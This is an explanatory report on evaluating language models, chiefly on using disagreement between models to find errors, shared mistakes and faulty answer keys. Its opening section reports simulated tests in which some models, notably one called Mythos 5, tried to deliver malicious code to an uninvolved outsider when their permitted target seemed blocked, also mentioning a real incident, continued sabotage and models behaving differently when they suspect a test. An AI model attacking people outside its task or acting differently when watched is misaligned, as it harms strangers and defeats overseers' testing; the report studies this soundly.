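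Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then tested this and other models in simulations without access to the real internet. One set used 100 new scenarios, each with a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to break into it, to test whether the model would attack an outsider instead. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

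| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
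| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 meets all four conditions. It is far too large to be run-to-run noise, and it occurs in a describable class of tasks, long cybersecurity ones where the permitted route seems blocked. The July incident shows that such cases occur outside simulations, and an attack on a stranger is much worse than a wrong answer.

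At the bottom of the table, however, Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery in one run of 300 and Opus 5.5 in none, which is no evidence that their true rates differ. By the rule of three, Opus 5.5's true rate in such scenarios could be as high as 1%. The 300 runs are three repeats of 100 scenarios, so the limit could be nearer 3% if repeats of a scenario usually end the same way.

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but probably for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. The other set of simulations supports this. Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the original task at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and added up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes, such as that the maintainer was a real person. GPT-5.5 frequently continued the attack or prepared to, while Opus 5.5 never did in 225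 runs. When asked directly, both consistently said that attacking would harm real people, so a test made up of such questions would not have shown this difference. The other models in the main comparison gave the same answer once the notes made the facts clear.

UK AISI also reports differences in earlier tests of whether models continue harmful work already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7.

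### Why awareness of the test matters

In the 100 scenarios, the Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often than it did. But they also raised the possibility much more often that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to situations that a model takes to be real.

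The problem is that the measured rate mixes two kinds of run. If a model suspects a test in a share *s* of runs and never attacks in those, then

measured attack rate = (1 − *s*) × attack rate when it suspects nothing.

If Opus 5 suspected a test in half of its runs, its measured rate of 1% would mean a rate of 2% in the runs where it suspected nothing. If it suspected a test in 90% of runs, that rate would be 10%. For that rate to match Mythos 5's 60%, Opus 5 would have to suspect a test in more than 98% of runs. Suspicion could easily explain part of the improvement, but it could explain all of it only if Opus 5 suspected a test in almost every run.

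A model may suspect a test without writing it down, so looking only at runs where the model doesn't mention one wouldn't settle the question. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it as at least partly an alignment test 45% of the time, although being asked may have prompted the idea.

Anthropic's audits use tools that read a model's internal activity to look for unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the audits found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the newer Mythos 5.2. But cheema objects that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of whether that awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

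A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may instead attack more readily, because it thinks nobody will be hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. This belief does little to excuse the attacks, which were outside the scope of its task anyway. Mythos 5 had also described the real maintainer as simulated, often on grounds that Järviniemi and colleagues judge invalid, such as the project containing a file for AI coding assistants.

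Tests that look more like real use give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI uses it to replay earlier conversations. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI recorded in advance its forecasts of how often 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour would occur. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts. Awareness of being tested was also close to its level in real use. The approach is less precise for very rare behaviour, and it is hardest to apply to agents, because a realistic replay has to reproduce the files, network services and other systems they depend on.

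## Disagreement without an answer key, and errors that models share

Nobody has a complete answer key for how a model should behave, and a company that runs a model on new material seldom knows the right answers in advance. It can still compare two models' answers. When a question has exactly one right answer and the models differ, at least one of them is wrong, so

first model's error rate + second model's error rate ≥ share of items on which they differ.

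Models A and B give different answers to 120 of 1,000 items, so their error rates must add up to at least 12%. They actually add up to 20%. Disagreement sets a minimum for the combined error rate but no maximum, because two models that agree on every item could both be wrong every time. If a question has several acceptable answers, even the minimum no longer holds.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a migration task on which testers tried a second model to save money. It disagreed with the first model on one unit of work, and that disagreement led the testers to the first wrong translation that their checks had accepted. They treat disagreement as strong evidence that something deserves a look, and agreement as weak evidence of correctness.

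### Searching for gaps in a model specification

A *model specification* is a document in which a developer states how its models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for problems in OpenAI's specification by finding requests on which models respond differently, much as query by committee does for training examples. Their method has five steps:

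1. Draw 150,000 pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models have expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty".
2. Have a language model write a request that sets the two values against each other, plus two versions in which the user already leans towards one of them.
3. Collect responses from twelve models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.
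4. Have Claude 4 Opus write a scale of possible responses for each value, from 0 (strongly opposes it) to 6 (strongly favours it), and place each response on the scale.
5. Take the standard deviation of the models' scores for each value, and use the larger of the two as the disagreement score.

If five models score 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 on a value, the standard deviation is about 2. The study counts 1.5 or more as high, so at least two models must be three or more points apart. At least one pair of models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 of the more than 300,000 distinct scenarios, and most of the models diverged on over 70,000.

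Three of the twelve models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then judged whether responses from the five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's specification. Since o3 is one of those five, it also graded its own responses. In the table, a response fails if at least two of the three graders called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | All five pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
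|---|---|---|---|
| The whole collection | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When Zhang, Sleight and colleagues grouped scenarios by how much the OpenAI models disagreed, the share that all five failed ranged from 0.7% at the lowest level to 9.7% at the highest. They argue that these unanimous failures suggest a problem with the specification itself. If five very different responses all break the rules, perhaps no response could satisfy them.

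The table supports a weaker conclusion, that unanimous failures rise mostly alongside failures of every kind, which could simply mean that high-disagreement requests are harder. Among scenarios with at least one failure, all five models failed in 4.6% of the random sample and 6.2% of the sample with high disagreement between OpenAI models, a difference well within sampling error. Disagreement still helps reviewers find unanimous failures, since they would find about 51 in 1,000 high-disagreement scenarios, compared with about 11 in 1,000 random ones.

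The grading is also inconsistent. On average, two graders gave the same verdict on 72% of responses. Because they flagged about 40% of responses overall, chance would produce 52% agreement. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. The failure rate also depends heavily on how many graders must object to fail a response. At the highest level of disagreement, it is 9.7% if all of them must object and 49.4% if one objection is enough.

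Three of the twelve models under test (Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3) also wrote the scenarios. They refused to write many of the riskiest requests, so the collection contains few such requests. The percentages come from artificial dilemmas and are weak evidence of how often a model breaks its specification in ordinary use.

### Three explanations for a difference in behaviour

A high disagreement score may mean that the specification is unclear, that a model is misaligned, or that the models have legitimately different characters. The study contains likely examples of all three.

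| Explanation | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear specification | On charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one OpenAI model stressed fairness and another stressed the market | Careful readers of the specification also reach opposite verdicts |
| Misaligned model | Grok 4 told an undecided voter to choose Kamala Harris, and GPT-4.1 told the same voter to choose Joe Biden | The response breaks a rule that readers agree on |
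| Difference of character | Claude models more often express ethical responsibility, and Gemini emotional depth | The pattern recurs across many requests, and each response is acceptable |

Comparing models that share a specification helps separate these explanations, because a difference between two OpenAI models can't come from two companies having different rules. It could still come from chance, which rerunning each model would reveal, or from software around the model. For example, Claude 4 Opus refused to draw up a study plan for synthetic biology, and Zhang, Sleight and colleagues attribute many such differences between Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet to a separate safety filter on Opus.

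A model that disagrees with most others may still be right, because the majority can share a fault. The study calls a response an outlier if its score differs by at least four points from the scores of nine or more of the other eleven models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most outliers, Grok often by complying with requests that others resisted and Claude by refusing requests that others considered harmless. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The graders judged that this broke the specification's rule about presenting views from across the spectrum of opinion, although the specification also asks for factual accuracy. A search for disagreement would have missed this conflict between the specification's principles.

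### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Under some conditions, evaluators can use disagreement between models to estimate their error rates without an answer key. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in chance elements such as the order of the training data. The share of new images on which the two gave different labels was close to the share that each got wrong. This is surprising because two models that are each wrong on 34% of images could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 68% of them.

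Jiang and colleagues proved that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal on average if the collection of all possible training runs is *calibrated*. This means that when 80% of runs choose a label, the label is right 80% of the time. If 80% of runs answer "cat" and 20% answer "dog" on each photograph in a group, two random runs disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of the photographs. If the runs are calibrated, 80% of the photographs show cats, which a random run gets wrong 20% of the time, and 20% show dogs, which it gets wrong 80% of the time. The error rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%.

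The first two rows below come from Jiang and colleagues. The others use D'Amour and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 and McCoy and colleagues' results for the 100 copies of BERT.

| Model and test | Error rate | Disagreement between two copies |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, different training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, same images in a different order | 33.5% | 30.2% |
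| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 24.1% | 16.0% |
| BERT on MNLI | about 16% | 6.9% |
| BERT on HANS's swapped sentences | 81% | at most 31% |

The last figure follows from the scores. With two possible labels and an average accuracy of 19%, two copies can differ on at most about 2 × 0.19 × 0.81, or 31%, of the items. Estimates of BERT's error rate based on disagreement would have been off by a factor of more than two on both tests. The copies were not calibrated, because all 100 were wrong on 526 MNLI items. In a calibrated collection, a label that no run predicts is never correct.

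Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular because checking calibration requires the right answers. They also found that calibration worsens as the runs disagree more, so the estimate is least reliable where a warning would be most useful. Jiang and colleagues accept that users would need labelled data unless they already knew that calibration held. In their tests on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the match between disagreement and error often held when the style changed, but for pretrained models it failed in three cases, including classifiers trained on photographs and tested on sketches.

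*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to estimate a model's accuracy on a new kind of data using labels only for the old kind. For many collections of neural networks, accuracy on the new data rises roughly in a straight line with accuracy on the old data, and agreement between pairs of networks on the two kinds of data follows nearly the same line. A tester can fit the line to agreement, which needs no labels, and use it to convert a model's known accuracy on the old data into an estimate for the new. For example, if the line has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −10 points, a model with 80% accuracy on the old data should get about 62% on the new.

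Without labels, the tester can check that the agreement figures fall on a line, but not that accuracy follows the same line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* doesn't claim that the pattern is universal. The pattern would mislead a tester whose models all rely on a cue that stops working on the new data, because the models could keep agreeing while their accuracy collapsed.

A second model can provide a rougher signal of whether a single answer is correct. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a second model processes the first model's answer once, without writing its own. Measures from this step predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did on MMLU and TriviaQA (a test of factual knowledge), and slightly better on GSM8K.

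### The size of the blind spot

A is wrong on 90 of the 1,000 items, and B is right on 40 of those. If the two models behave like an average pair on the HELM leaderboard, B gives a different wrong answer on another 20 and the same wrong answer on the remaining 30. A reviewer who checks all 120 disagreements would find 60 of A's errors, but would have no reason to check the other 30 because the models agree on them.

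Gorbett and colleagues study the simplest version of this problem, in which two models judge whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. If each model has a 20% error rate and their errors are uncorrelated, both accept 4% of false claims. If the correlation is 0.36, both accept 9.8%. In tests of 15 open models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, after adjusting for some models' tendency to say yes.

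Measuring similarity fairly is harder than it looks, because two accurate models agree often simply by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A CAPA of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and the maximum is 1. An older measure, *error consistency*, uses the same formula but counts two different wrong answers as agreement. A and B are both right or both wrong on 90% of items, compared with 81.98% by chance, so their error consistency is 0.45. CAPA counts them as agreeing only on the 880 items (88%) where they give the same answer. On questions with four options, chance agreement is 0.91 × 0.89 + (0.09 × 0.11)/3, or 81.32%, so their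 CAPA is 0.36.

That calculation treats each model as certain of its answer. When the models' probabilities are available, CAPA uses the chance that the two models would agree if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. This avoids treating a model that gives two options 51% and 49% as completely disagreeing with one that gives them 49% and 51%. Two identical models also score below 1 if they are unsure.

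### Do stronger models make more similar mistakes?

Several studies find that models share errors. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models were more similar to each other on both MMLU-Pro and BBH. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

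Kim and colleagues reached a similar result with a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement, compared with 2.2 points for coming from the same company. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, company and architecture mattered more than accuracy, adding 6.6 and 7.6 points. Models can also resemble each other closely without any public sign of it. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 have no publicly stated connection, but they gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

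More recent models show the same tendency. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on RewardBench, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five small open models averaged 66%, and the correlation among their errors was 0.20. Adjusting for which items were difficult for the open models barely changed the correlation among the frontier models.

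Models also increasingly agree with each other on a task with no right answer. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared the passages that models and human readers mark in a text. On a scale where 0 is chance, two readers agree at 0.041, two models from 2024 at 0.056 and two from 2026 at 0.178. The size of the gap between models and readers depends on the procedure, since it halved when the models' choices went through the same sampling as the readers'.

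Wrong answer keys could exaggerate the trend on ordinary tests. If 2% of a test's keys are wrong and all the models answer those items correctly, the items make up 5% of the apparent errors for models that score 60%, and 40% for models that score 95%. The models also give the same "wrong" answer on every one of these items. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and two of three Claude models shared wrong answers on GPQA more often than chance would predict, but it used only 46 questions. On one of them, the key was B and all four models answered D. Someone would have to check such items by hand to learn whether the models or the key were wrong.

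### Choosing a varied pool

In two studies, using models from different companies or families did little to prevent shared mistakes. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. When Gorbett and colleagues tried to detect false claims from models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method of reading the activity, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

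Under this formula, improving accuracy often reduces shared errors more than lowering the correlation does. For two models with error rates of 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces that share to 6.8%.

Adding weaker models makes a pool more varied but lowers its average accuracy. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the errors of frontier models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. The table applies the formula to a frontier judge that makes 80 errors in 1,000 choices between two responses, using the study's average accuracies and correlations.

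| Second judge | Errors of the first that it reveals | Disagreements to review |
|---|---|---|
| Another frontier model (92% accurate) | 32 | 65 |
| Small open model (66% accurate) | 44 | 348 |

The weaker judge reveals more errors, but the reviewer has to examine more than five times as many cases. That may be worthwhile when a missed error is dangerous. Weaker models are less helpful for choosing an answer by majority vote. A mixed group of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, similarly found that majority votes among three models were on average less accurate than the best of the three.

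The average correlation among a pool of models doesn't determine how often they all fail on the same item. Chen proves this in general, and an example with three models and four items is enough to show it.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models that fail in the first pool** | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Models that fail in the second pool** | None | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 |

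In both pools, each model fails on half the items and each pair fails together on one item in four, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. Yet only the first pool has an item on which every model fails. Chen found that 67 real models all failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted from the pairwise correlations.

Question format also affects how often all the models fail together. On multiple-choice questions from GPQA, the models never all failed the same question, since with dozens of models some will guess correctly. When Chen removed the options, all the models failed on 10 of 79 questions. Comparing the models' answers misses such failures only if the models also give the same wrong answer, which is less likely when they write their own.

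If the right answers are known for a small sample of items, a tester can use them to choose models that fail on different items. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a method that needs no known answers. They estimate how much structure two models' responses to the same open-ended prompts share by measuring how much better the responses compress together than separately, as in file compression, after correcting for length and the mix of characters. Among 38 models, pairs whose responses shared less structure also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Groups of five models chosen this way produced about a tenth fewer wrong majority votes than groups of similar ability. Choosing models whose responses differed in meaning gave no such benefit after controlling for the difference in structure.

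### Detecting mistakes on which models agree

Contrast sets can expose a mistake that every model makes, but someone has to write them. Gorbett and colleagues use a related idea that needs no answer key. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as 61 being less than 72 and 61 being greater than 72, so that exactly one is true. If two models each accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one. The fraction of pairs where this happens is a minimum for the fraction of false claims that both models accept.

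Suppose that two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and that in 6 of those 10 they both also accept the true claim. The check proves 6 shared errors. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Without an answer key, this looks the same as accepting the true claim and rejecting the false one. The check therefore finds the fewest errors in models that rarely contradict themselves, even if those models are often wrong.

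Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on the models' internal activity to find false claims that both models accept. On data like its training data, the detector ranked a false claim as more suspicious than a true one 82% of the time. On unfamiliar datasets this fell to 64–66%, where guessing would give 50%. Training the detector also requires labelled examples, so people still have to check some answers on which the models agree.

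## How selecting on disagreement distorts results

If a tester chooses items based on models' answers and then scores the same models on those items, the scores can't be read like those of an ordinary test. Some distortions affect only the absolute scores, while others can cause the wrong model to rank first.

### Inflated gaps

Models A and B score 91% and 89% on 1,000 items, of which 100 are discordant. On those 100 alone, A scores 60% and B scores 40%. A is still ahead by 20 items, but they are now 20 out of 100:

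gap on discordant items = net gap / discordance rate = 2 points / 0.10 = 20 points.

Selecting on disagreement inflates the gap between two models' scores most when the models are most alike. CalmeRys-78B-Orpo and calme-2.4-rys-78b, two of the models in Kotawala's counts, score a tenth of a point apart on MMLU-Pro, and one is right and the other wrong on only 52 of its 12,032 items. On those 52, one model scores 62% and the other 38%.

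Keeping only the discordant items doesn't change which of the two models is ahead, because the removed items counted equally for both. But the scores no longer show how accurate the models are overall. Exactly one model is right on each discordant item, so the two scores add up to 100% whether the models are excellent or poor.

This perfect opposition can also make a significance test misleading. A test that treats 60% and 40% as independent results on 100 items each gives a *p*-value of about 0.005. But on these items A is right whenever B is wrong, and vice versa, so the gap varies more by chance than the test assumes. McNemar's test accounts for this and gives 0.057, the same value as for the full 1,000 items.

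In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rescored the top thirty systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard using only the 209 of its 500 tasks that some but not all of the top twenty had solved. The gap between first and thirtieth place grew from 8.8 points to 18.7, but McNemar's test found no significant difference within any of the 29 pairs of neighbouring systems, either before or after the rescoring. Three pairs of neighbours swapped places. Each swap must have involved a system ranked below twentieth, because the top twenty all had the same result on every task removed. Liu and colleagues warn that it would mislead readers to present the wider gap as evidence that the smaller set of tasks distinguishes the systems better.

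### Regression to the mean

Suppose models P and Q are identical. Each always passes the same 800 of 1,000 items and has a 50% chance of passing each of the other 200. Both score about 90%, and they disagree on about 100 items. On about 50 of these, P passes and Q fails. A tester might list those 50 as Q's weaknesses, but on a fresh run each model would pass about half of them.

This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of results picked for being extreme to be less extreme when measured again. If Q's developer tries a fix and retests Q on the 50 items it failed, the score rises from zero to about 50% even if the fix does nothing. Choosing only one model's failures also distorts the ranking by putting that model behind. Keeping all 100 discordant items treats P and Q alike, but the gap between their scores still has a standard deviation of 10 points from chance alone.

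The share of failures that disappear in another run depends on the task. Across four runs of GPT-5.1 on *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, the result varied on 118 of the 200 questions, and between 42% and 69% of the failures were on questions that the model got right in another run.

In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) measured how much of an item-by-item comparison is noise. They asked whether larger versions of BERT are better on every item or only on average. On MNLI, one copy of their largest version did worse than one copy of the next largest on 4.5% of items and better on 7%. But two copies of the smaller of these versions, differing only in the random seed of their final training, disagreed on about 8% of items, even though their accuracies differed by only 0.1 points. If those disagreements split equally in both directions, one copy would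 look worse than the other on up to 4% of items.

To correct for this, Zhong and colleagues pretrained each of five sizes of BERT ten times and trained each result on the task five times. For any two sizes, they then made a comparison in which only chance could produce a difference:

1. For each item, compare how often the large and small models get it right.
2. Form two mixed groups, each containing half of the large models and half of the small ones, and compare the groups in the same way.
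3. Subtract the share of items on which one mixed group falls behind the other by some chosen margin from the share on which the large models fall behind the small ones by that margin.

The largest BERT was right at least 40 points less often than the smallest on 4.2% of MNLI items, compared with 0.3% for the mixed groups. The difference between these shares is provably, on average, no more than the true share of items on which the larger model is worse. The largest BERT was therefore worse on at least 3.9% of items, even though its overall accuracy was 10 points higher. For the two largest sizes, the same method gives a minimum of only 1.2%. The true share could be closer to the 4.5% from the single comparison, but that comparison alone provides little evidence for it.

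Newer models have a similar problem. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in which 21% to 28% of items changed reliably between versions. Comparing single runs missed 42% of those items and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged ones. At these rates, more than half of the flagged items would be unchanged.

Some differences persist across repeated runs. Xu and Wu ran GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 50 times each on 900 questions. They counted a question as reliably changed if its pass rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on 100 olympiad mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points, with 17 problems reliably better and 6 reliably worse. In all nine comparisons, between 12% and 24% of questions reliably changed, with some improving and others getting worse.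 The share would probably be lower on tests such as MMLU-Pro, which Xu and Wu left out because these models' results varied on too few of its questions.

### Wrong answer keys in filtered tests

Adversarial filters tend to keep items with wrong answer keys, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam. Suppose a developer starts with 10,000 items, 300 of which (3%) have wrong keys, and keeps only those that a filtering model appears to get wrong. If the model gets 95% of the 9,700 sound items right, it fails the other 485. If it also never gives the same wrong answer as the key, all 300 items with wrong keys remain, and they make up 38% of the 785 items kept.

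| Filtering model's true accuracy | Sound items kept | Miskeyed items kept | Share with wrong keys | Score of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,940 | 300 | 13% | 87% |
| 95% | 485 | 300 | 38% | 62% |
| 99% | 97 | 300 | 76% | 24% |

As the filtering model improves, it removes more correctly keyed items, so the share of wrong keys among the remaining items rises. This assumes that the model never matches a wrong key. If the 95% model matched the wrong key on a third of the miskeyed items, 200 of those items would remain and their share would fall to 29%.

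Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how selecting images that classifiers get wrong raises the share of wrong labels. The study used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have relabelled from scratch. Of the original labels, 11.1% were wrong. The share was 28% among the quarter of images that ResNet-50 got wrong, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in a larger group got wrong. Each time the number of remaining images halved, the share of wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.4. Such a filter is meant to find correctly labelled images of a single object that no classifier recognises, but only 11% of the 1,892 were of this kind.

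These figures also show that classifiers often match wrong labels. If ResNet-50 never had, wrong labels would have accounted for about 44% of its apparent errors, not 28%. At least one of the 66 classifiers matched the wrong label on about four-fifths of the wrongly labelled images. Wrong labels still made up 61% of the images where all 66 disagreed with the label, because fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled images met that condition.

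Developers can prevent this by the way they filter and check the images. ImageNet-A's developers let the classifiers choose among only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and people then selected clear photographs of single objects. One annotator who labelled a sample without seeing the original labels found errors in 10%, no more than in ImageNet itself. ImageNet-Hard, which keeps images that a classifier called CLIP misclassified in all of 324 zoomed crops, had more errors. According to the new labels, the answer key had no correct answer for 32% of its images from ImageNet.

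Errors in the answer key lower absolute scores, as the last column of the table shows, and can change rankings by giving credit to models that make the same errors. The effect on rankings may be small, though. When Guo rescored the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard with corrected answers, the best model's accuracy changed by 1 point and models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

### Wrong answer keys and disagreement

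If an item's answer key is wrong and every model answers correctly, all the models are marked wrong, so choosing items by disagreement leaves that item out. An item with a wrong key is included only if a model happens to give the wrong answer listed in the key.

Suppose the same 10,000 items now have four answer options each, and that a stronger model has a true accuracy of 95% and a weaker one 85%. Suppose also that the models err independently and that each error is equally likely to be any of the three wrong options.

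| Items | Only the stronger model gets credit | Only the weaker model gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| 9,700 with correct keys | 1,382 | 412 |
| 300 with wrong keys | 5 | 15 |

Miskeyed items, whose answer keys are wrong, make up about 1% of the discordant items, compared with 3% of the whole test and 38% of the filtered test. On miskeyed items, the weaker model is marked correct and the stronger one incorrect three times as often as the reverse, because the weaker model makes more mistakes that can match the key. Wrong keys are therefore about ten times as common among items where only the weaker model is marked correct (3.5%) as among items where only the stronger model is (0.3%).

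Zhong and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. They checked the labels of items that the smallest BERT nearly always got right and the largest nearly always got wrong, along with items from the rest of the test, without knowing which group each item came from. On MNLI, 9% of the labels in the first group were wrong and another 17% were debatable, compared with 5% each in the rest of the test. Two thirds of the labels in the first group were correct, so wrong labels explain only part of the larger model's failures.

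Ambiguous items are more likely than miskeyed items to be discordant. If 300 of the 10,000 items have two defensible answers and the key accepts only one, two models that each choose between them at random will be discordant on about 150, which would be about 8% of all discordant items. Land and Bikel found several kinds of items without a stable best answer in language-model benchmarks, including questions with duplicate options, questions whose answers depend on a convention, and pairs of nearly equivalent responses. On such items, selecting by disagreement mostly inflates gaps with noise, but it can also change a ranking if one model shares the preferences of whoever wrote the key.

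### What corrected tests reveal

The best-known early study of wrong answer keys is *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021). They used models to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used datasets and checked flagged items by asking five crowd workers about each one. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the datasets. Correcting the wrong labels or removing the mislabeled items hardly changed the rankings of image classifiers on the full test sets.

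When 34 models were scored only on the mislabelled ImageNet images, correcting the labels nearly reversed their ranking. NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn the systematic mistakes in the labels.

The selection of these images may exaggerate the reversal. No answer can match both the old label and the new one, so a high score under one set of labels limits the score under the other. ResNet-50 was also used to flag the images, and each corrected label is an alternative that it produced and most of the workers agreed with. ResNet-50 rose from 20th place to second, so the new ranking may partly measure how closely a classifier resembles ResNet-50.

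Selecting items on which models disagree can make mislabelled images a much larger part of a test. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that ResNet-18 would score higher than ResNet-50 on the corrected labels if the share of originally mislabelled images rose from 2.9% to about 9%.

In text benchmarks, wrong keys can account for most of the apparent failures of a good model. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, built "platinum" versions of fifteen older benchmarks. They ran several language models on a sample from each and inspected every question that at least one model appeared to get wrong, then corrected the key or removed the question if it was faulty. The share of the models' original errors that came from the benchmark varied enormously:

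| Benchmark | Errors caused by the benchmark |
|---|---|
| SingleEq, simple arithmetic problems | 93% |
| SVAMP, short arithmetic word problems | 77% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 48% |
| High-school mathematics questions from MMLU | 5% |

Models still averaged 5.2 errors on the 274 GSM8K questions that survived the inspection, down from 10.1 on the original 300, so some of their mistakes were real. Vendrow and colleagues note that they could miss a faulty question if every model gave the same answer as the key. Their search shows that although the concentration of wrong keys among failures ruins a test made up of those failures, it can help reviewers find the faulty questions.

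### Keys that depend on who judges

When people compare two responses to an open-ended request, their preference serves as the answer key. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared the verdicts of experts and crowd workers on pairs of responses from six models. Two experts and two crowd workers judged each pair. On 2,885 pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Pairs that produce agreement within each group are probably easier than average, so Jha treats the 9.2% as a minimum. Even so, experts and crowd workers ranked the six models in the same order.

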